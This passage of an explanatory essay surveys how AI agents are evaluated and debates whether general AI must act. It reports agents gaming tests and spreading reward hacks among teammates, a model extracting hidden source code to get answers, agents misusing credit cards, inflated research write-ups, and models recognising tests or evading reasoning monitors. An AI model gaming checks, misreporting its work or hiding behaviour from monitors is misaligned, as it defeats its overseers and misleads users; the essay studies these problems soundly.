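The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of the commands it flagged would be innocent. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and the other models scored below 53. Researchers had inserted the cheating into 128 of the recordings, so the results may not carry over exactly to cheating that agents devise themselves.

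Testers can make cheating easier to detect by planting a way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a set of command-line tasks, so that a program can check whether an agent used the planted cheat. This removes the need for a human or model judge, but the program detects only the kinds of cheating that its designers prepared for.

Teams of agents are even harder to test fairly, because cheating spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

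The effect also carried over to a new problem. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were given a different problem and an empty shared record. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. If a tester clears the shared files but lets the agents keep their memories, the results may therefore still depend on an earlier task.

### Models that recognise a test

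An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, and told safety researchers so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

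One sign that a model has recognised a test is what OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming", in which the model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward it. Researchers can count such remarks, but a model can recognise a test without writing about it, and Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already did. GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests, so a lack of remarks is weak evidence that a model took the test for real work.

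Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. If it misbehaves at rate m₁ when it recognises a test and m₂ when it doesn't, the tester will measure

a m₁ + (1 − a) m₂

If a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. Its users would see a rate closer to 5%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model that recognises a test does things it would avoid with real people.

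This makes some very good results hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't show the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on test recognition.

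Whether an agent recognises that it is being tested probably matters less when the test measures only skill. An agent that can't edit a spreadsheet won't learn how by realising that someone is grading it. But an agent that realises this might concentrate on what the grader is likely to check and neglect the rest.

### One success or eight in a row

Most benchmarks report the average share of successes. A clinic that uses an agent to handle the same kind of request every day also needs to know how consistently it succeeds. In 2024, researchers at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k with their benchmark τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

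pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% success rate would succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). When τ-bench came out, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the benchmark's online-shop tasks.

Despite its similar name, pass@k is a very different measure, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as proofs, where a checker can pick out a successful attempt.

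The 43% figure is correct only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Real agents often repeat the same mistake, as they did in the office study, and this changes the result. The table compares two imaginary agents, both with an average success rate of 90%.

| | Succeeds once | Succeeds eight times out of eight | Succeeds at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
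| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent that completes 90% of its attempts on average can have a pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% for an agent that has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, and 90% for one that always fails the same tenth of tasks and always completes the rest. The second agent is easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

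Testers have to repeat each task to find out which kind of agent they have. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. Testers then average these estimates over all the tasks.

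Repeating long tests is expensive. At about $72 per task, running Claude Opus 4.8 once on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 costs about $7,800, and running it eight times would cost about $62,000. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, a score of 32% from a single run has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 41%. Two agents' scores on the same test can differ by several points by chance.

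### What a success costs

An agent that tries a task ten times, or thinks for an hour before each click, may score higher than a cheaper one without being more useful. In October 2025, researchers led from Princeton University published the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which made this visible by reporting cost next to accuracy. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Having the models reason longer lowered accuracy in most comparisons. They also used language models to read the records of the attempts, and found agents that searched Hugging Face for the benchmark itself and agents that misused credit cards while booking flights.

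Those prices and models are now history, but the case for publishing costs has become stronger as tasks have grown longer. Qian recommends reporting dollars per attempt and per verified success, because models use tokens too differently for token counts to be comparable. The total should cover the model, its tools, the computers it runs on and the checking. If an attempt costs m, checking it costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, then

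cost per verified success = (m + c) / p

Suppose one agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $2 and succeeds a fifth of the time. Counting only the agents' own costs, each success costs $20 with the first and $10 with the second. If a person also spends $15 worth of time checking each attempt, those figures rise to $50 and $85, making the second agent more expensive per success. These figures exclude any damage from mistakes the checker misses.

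Developers have begun to publish how long tasks take as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from a simulation, but they show that the scores alone understate the improvement.

An average time can still hide a missed deadline, such as a link that expires. For tasks with deadlines, Qian proposes counting the opportunities R that an agent has to act before time runs out. An agent that acts at opportunity r scores (R − r + 1)/R, and one that misses the deadline scores zero. If a clinic holds an appointment long enough for five opportunities and the agent confirms at the second, the agent scores 0.8.

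### Whether users agree with the scores

Even an accurate score may not match what users value, because most benchmarks have the agent work alone on a complete set of instructions. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied more than 15,000 people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Each time the agent stopped, the software invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. The researchers randomly assigned models to conversations and compared the ratings with the models' results on seven benchmarks.

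GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it about 8% lower and preferred Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching types of work. The benchmarks and ratings differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19.0% ahead on the benchmark and 17.9% behind in the ratings. In conversations with GPT-5, users also sent 32% fewer messages and uploaded finished code 16% less often, which the researchers take as a sign that people gave up sooner.

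The study's correlations are less convincing because each rests on only seven pairs of numbers. With so few pairs, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 or below about −0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these is. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, benchmark gains and rating gains had a correlation of 0.66. Between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the researchers report a negative correlation, −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text, but the numbers in that table give about +0.3.

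The ratings also have limits. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, those who did tended to send more messages, and some comparisons may be based on as few as 35 ratings. The models date from 2025. A user can also give five stars to a program with a fault that won't show up for months, just as a grader can pass a file that an accountant would reject.

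## Measuring agents by length of task and by real work

An agent that scores 90% might be good at two-minute jobs or at two-day jobs, depending on the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, therefore reports the length of the tasks an agent can complete instead of a percentage. Other testers give agents projects that clients have already paid people to do. Both methods give employers a better idea of how much work an agent could take over.

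### How METR finds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR therefore starts by paying people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

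The agent then attempts each task six times. A program grades the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so P is one half. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the successes and failures.

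With a horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, the curve gives these predictions:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |
| 108 hours | 23% |

For 80% success, β·log₂(h/t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. With β = 0.6, log₂(h/t) ≈ 2.31, so h/t ≈ 4.96 and t ≈ 5.4 hours. A β of 0.6 is realistic. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.56.

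Success falls more slowly on this curve as tasks get longer than it would if errors compounded at a constant rate, in which case the model would complete only about 6% of 108-hour tasks. But the curve also predicts more failures on very short tasks than a constant error rate would. Someone who needs 99% reliability could give this model only tasks of up to eight minutes, and that figure is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

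The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less time. A long task must also be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

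A model may reliably complete some tasks at its time horizon and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

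| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
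| Best public models in November 2026 | – | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks | – |

In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year. Estimates depend on which years and tasks are included. In January, METR got 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the period since 2023, and 89 days for the period since 2024. The November estimate is much faster than the long-run trend, but it isn't clear evidence that progress has sped up again since 2025. The rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 works out to 4.2 months per doubling, though the two measurements come from different tasks.

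Forecasters have found the series hard to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when Cotra was working at METR, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too low. METR's November figure is fairly close to the January forecast, although the new tasks make this a loose comparison.

### What could be wrong with the number

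METR has few very long tasks, and it has timed people on even fewer. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had done only five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. It added longer tasks for the November update, but timing people on tasks that long is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

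The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original set with the January one, its estimates for the same models changed, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and falling by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

Errors in the human timings affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several kinds of timing error. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

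METR's averages also leave out people who failed, so a task that only the fastest of three people finishes looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the other direction, because its testers are unfamiliar with the projects and so take longer than the usual staff would. The trend itself could be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, since the long tasks would look too short and the growth in horizons would look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

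A doubling may also require more progress in one part of the scale than in another. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect the scale, while all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

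For some models, the horizon depends mainly on how METR treats cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon would have been very different if such attempts were counted as successes rather than failures.

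The biggest limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, which fits the trouble agents had with short OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

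For the November update, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated last year's models "clearly below the bar" on test design and rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

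Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work, using data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do on tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. A 33-fold gap would reduce the 5.4 hours in the example above to about ten minutes.

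Naam's comparison is rough because the horizons on METR's scale were converted from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR. Some of the tasks that employees give an agent may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But even if the true gap is much smaller than 33, a 27-hour horizon is no reason to expect an agent to do half of an office's three-day jobs, and METR doesn't claim that it is.

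### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by starting with real jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and about $580 per project. A few very large projects could raise these averages.

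The agent gets the whole project and has to deliver the finished product. Evaluators judge whether a client would consider it at least as good as the professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, so an almost finished job gets no credit, as with binary completion on OSWorld 2.0.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
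| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported the November results. In 13 months, the best agents went from passing 6 of the 240 projects to passing about 99. The 41.3% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, far smaller than the increase.

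Part of the improvement in the table comes from better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety ran its July tests with stronger software around the models than before. For a client, though, it makes little difference which part of the system improved.

These results make it harder to dismiss METR's horizon as a peculiarity of software tests. Fable 5.2 succeeds on roughly two-fifths of paid projects that average about 25 hours, and the best models METR has tested succeed on half of its 27-hour tasks. These figures are close partly by luck, because the two sets of work have little in common and METR's figure may not be for the same model. But agents can now do some work that seemed almost untouched by automation a year ago.

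The projects still leave out a lot of a freelancer's job. They are self-contained, so the agent doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price or work out what a vague request means over several calls. Someone also has to identify the 59% of deliveries that fall short. Noticing a missing scene in a video might take a minute, but a client who isn't an architect could easily miss a mistake in an architectural drawing.

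### A broader exam for office and technical work

Agents' Last Exam covers more kinds of work, with outcomes that testers can verify. More than 300 industry experts supplied and checked its tasks, which are long professional workflows from 55 sub-industries. The first version had over 1,500 tasks, 147 of them public, and a target of 5,000, according to Snorkel AI's archived page *Agents' Last Exam*.

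The current version has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists these results at the top of its table:

| Model | Tasks passed | Average score | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 157 hours |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 61 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 177 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 80 hours |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 69.8% | 125 hours |

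Gemini passed 56 tasks and Terra 51, a small gap, and the models ran in different harnesses, so the order means very little. The running times are more informative, since Kimi and Opus passed the same number of tasks, but Kimi took about half an hour per task and Opus nearly an hour and a half. As on OSWorld 2.0, average scores are far higher than pass rates.

Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of tasks in the first version of the exam and 43.4% in the current one. Because the model was the same, the increase reflects changes to the exam or to how Snorkel AI ran it, and comparing scores across versions would exaggerate progress.

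According to estimates in the archived table, running the whole exam cost about $1,340 with Opus 5.5 and $318 with GPT-6 Sol, which passed 32.2% of the tasks. That is about $24 per passed task for Opus and $7 for Sol, not including the cost of checking the work.

### Research, where nobody has the answer

All these tests depend on somebody knowing what good work looks like. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. AI research is a good place to look for that gap because it mixes programming, which agents do well, with decisions that no program can grade. Three studies from the second half of 2026 reached results that seem to conflict.

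In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. Epoch AI compared the improvements:

share of the gain = (agent's result − starting result) / (human method's result − starting result)

After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

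Kirgis and colleagues had agents carry out two whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Human researchers had worked on the same questions but not yet published their work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the results and rejected both. A second model in a different harness failed in similar ways. Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsh on rival answers to their own questions, but they were also unusually well placed to spot weak ones.

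Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) is evidence to the contrary. It covers eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the model chooses experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions. They recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, so it would need about 100 hours of computer time to reach a result that would take the best expert 230.

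The results may disagree partly because the models differ in age. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a lead of 2.3 times takes about three and a half months to develop, so models from the early summer would have been roughly level with the best experts. The July study tested agents from around that time, and Epoch AI's two fair results also come from models older than Opus 5.5.

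The rest probably comes from how much of the thinking people had already done. In *TasteVal*, people had set the problem and the measure of success. Opus 5.5 had to decide what to try next, and a bad choice wasted only some computer time. Epoch AI also supplied a number to improve, but sensible experiments weren't enough without a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work out what would count as an answer and when they had enough evidence for it, and no experiment could return an error message if they got that wrong.

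METR's test-design task belongs with the hardest of these. Within a year, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, which suggests that the weakness isn't permanent. It is much harder to say how fast the weakness is disappearing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Without such checks, it's harder to train the models and to measure whether the training worked.

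### More code, few more programs

Programming has plenty of automatic checks and some of the best agents, so any effect on finished products should appear there early. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose writing code makes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by a factor of

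1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An increase of 180% means k = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases speed up by a factor of 1.3, which matches the 30% increase. The remaining 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what users complain about. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only about 56% unless some of that other work also sped up.

This is only one possible explanation, and it depends on equating more coding activity with faster coding. Developers may also be putting more into each release, or starting projects they never finish. The 180% figure is also the top of a range, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

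Downloads didn't rise to match the extra activity either. An agent can help a developer publish an app in a weekend, but people will download it only if they want it.

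## Whether general AI has to act

A system that only answered questions, but answered every one as well as the best human expert, could explain how to move a dentist appointment or plan a research project. A person would then have to carry out every step. People disagree about whether such a system would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because they define AGI differently. They also disagree about whether anyone could build it without letting it act.

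### Four definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made acting part of intelligence itself. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

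Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

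Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a game in which the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two coins will show. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess and is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" is right 64% of the time and "one" only 32%. An agent that sees each result before guessing again can notice this and switch to "two", which it couldn't do if it had to write down all its guesses in advance.

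However, they define an action very broadly, as any symbol the agent sends. A chat model's reply counts, and a person who pastes an error message into the chat provides the environment's response. The definition therefore requires interaction, but not control of a mouse or access to a bank account. It also gives very little weight to any one realistic environment, such as a booking website, because describing it takes a long program, so doing slightly better in the coin game could raise Υ more than mastering Excel.

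Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn Υ into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on making decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights.

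OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The system that only answers questions would not meet this definition because it isn't autonomous, however much it helped its users. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but emphasises measurable performance instead of the autonomous pursuit of goals.

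Small changes of this kind can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look very late, but the researchers added 69 years when the question also required employers to adopt the machines.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated ability from autonomy in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system by how well it performs and how many kinds of task it covers. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The autonomy scale runs from a tool that people operate to an agent that works alone. *Definitional alignment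 before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this scale describes how people and the system interact and is not a condition for being general. Physical skills make a system more general in this scheme, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that they aren't required.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores an AI from 0 to 100% against a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Planning counts for a small part of the reasoning score, but acting has no category of its own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities, and it criticises existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people.

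| Definition | What it measures | Would a system that only answers questions qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | It gets some credit, but loses wherever it has to learn from its own actions |
| OpenAI | Autonomous performance of most valuable work | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Level and breadth of performance, with autonomy rated separately | Yes, as a highly capable tool |
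| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human cognitive abilities | Almost, if it forgets each conversation |

Choosing a definition settles what to call such a system, but not whether a system can become that good at answering without deciding what to look up, calculate and try.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The term "tool AI" became popular in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps finds the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose to agents, because agents would be more intelligent and more useful.

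Branwen expects agents to be more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a machine fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range can find the limit to within one degree in ten tests. A system that learned from tests at random temperatures would need about 2,000 tests to be as precise. An agent can also decide which part of a problem to think about more, as reasoning models now do routinely.

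The argument about usefulness is that carrying out an AI's advice by hand is slow. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. If a person took one minute to carry out each step on an AI's advice, a task would take more than five hours, while a skilled person typically needs about 1.6 hours without AI. Companies that let the software act would have a large advantage over companies that didn't.

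But a system can make most of these choices without any power over the outside world. It can search a library or run code on an isolated computer and still have no access to anyone's email. A tool could also suggest each of the ten temperatures and leave the tests to an engineer, which would take little extra time. And competition explains what companies will build, but not what general intelligence requires. Branwen's essay has held up well as a prediction about products, since companies now sell agents like Muse and Dots to consumers.

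*2026: This is AGI*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, goes further and says that AGI has arrived, calling long-horizon agents "functionally AGI". It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and breaks this down into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. It says that training on text supplied the knowledge, longer thinking the reasoning, and agents that can work for hours the iteration.

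Its main example is an agent that looks for someone to manage a startup's relations with software developers. The agent finds that job titles aren't much help, so it searches for conference talks, checks which speakers have an active following, and looks for signs that one of them might be ready to leave a job. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email. Each search depends on what the last one found, which shows why iteration matters. But the agent only reads public pages and writes a draft. It changes nothing outside its own notes, so a tool with a search engine could do the same work. The example also includes no check of whether the candidate was good or wanted the job.

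Sequoia admits that its authors are investors with no authority to define AGI, and that agents still lose track of information and confidently take wrong paths. It has also invested in companies that sell agents, including the legal AI company Harvey, so it profits if customers and other investors believe in agents. Sequoia's definition sets no minimum success rate, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that figures out nine jobs in ten from one that figures out only one in ten.

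Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, clearly expects AGI to act, but the remarks that sometimes put him on the same side of this debate are not an argument that it has to. When he called the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI in May 2026, he was talking about how society should prepare for more powerful systems, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports. He also said that agents had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path, and he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. By October, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he expected it within two to three years.

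### General ability from many limited services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become extremely capable without any single system that pursues broad goals of its own. AI research consists of tasks such as designing a model, collecting data, training and testing, which developers can automate one at a time. Once they have automated most of these tasks, they can quickly produce a new AI service for almost any job. The collection of services would then have general ability, because it could keep extending itself to new tasks. Each service would still have a defined job, a budget and an end point.

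A service that moves dentist appointments has to change the clinic's records, and Drexler doesn't object to that kind of action. But he thinks it is unnecessary to have an agent that keeps its own long-term goals and decides for itself what to do next.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose something similar, but mainly to save energy. They want to replace giant general models with many small ones, each trained on the concepts of one field. A small general model would receive a request, such as evaluating a new drug, send parts of it to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and help reconcile their answers.

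Work often doesn't divide so neatly. In the expense claim on OSWorld 2.0, a rule in one document determined what the agent had to look for in the inbox, the bank account and an old form. Some part of the system has to keep track of the purpose of the whole job and detect when one result affects another part of the work. If a coordinator does this for hundreds of steps, it is an agent by any ordinary definition, even if every service it uses is a simple tool.

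Drexler can answer that the coordinator is also limited, since its job ends when it submits the claim. Most agents in late 2026 also receive a task, finish it or fail, and stop. A standing agent, such as a dot that watches for price cuts, fits this description less well because it has no obvious end point, although its goal still comes from a person.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, accepts that agents may be powerful and considers that a reason not to build them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories according to how likely each one is:

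P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose there are two theories of how a disease works. The first has a 70% chance of being right and implies that a drug will help 90% of patients. The second has a 30% chance and implies that the drug will help 20%. The system would estimate that a new patient has a 69% chance of benefiting (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), instead of picking the more likely theory and answering 90%. It could also identify the experiment that would best distinguish the theories, which is one where they predict different results, but people would decide whether to run it.

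Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block it if that chance is too high. Long tasks would need a very low limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per action, a 318-step task could still carry about a 3% risk of harm if every action came close to the limit and the risks were independent.

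The difficulty is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask the predictor, for each button on the clinic's website, how likely pressing it is to lead to a Thursday appointment. A few lines of code could then press the button with the highest probability and repeat the question. A Scientist AI would therefore stay a tool only as long as everyone with access kept it that way, and Branwen's argument about competition suggests that some people wouldn't. The design would still have one advantage over an ordinary agent, because its goal would be in a short program that people can read and change rather than somewhere among billions of weights.

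It is harder to judge whether a system that just answers could match agents at difficult intellectual work. The best recent evidence comes from physics and mathematics, where such a system should have its best chance because the final product is only text.

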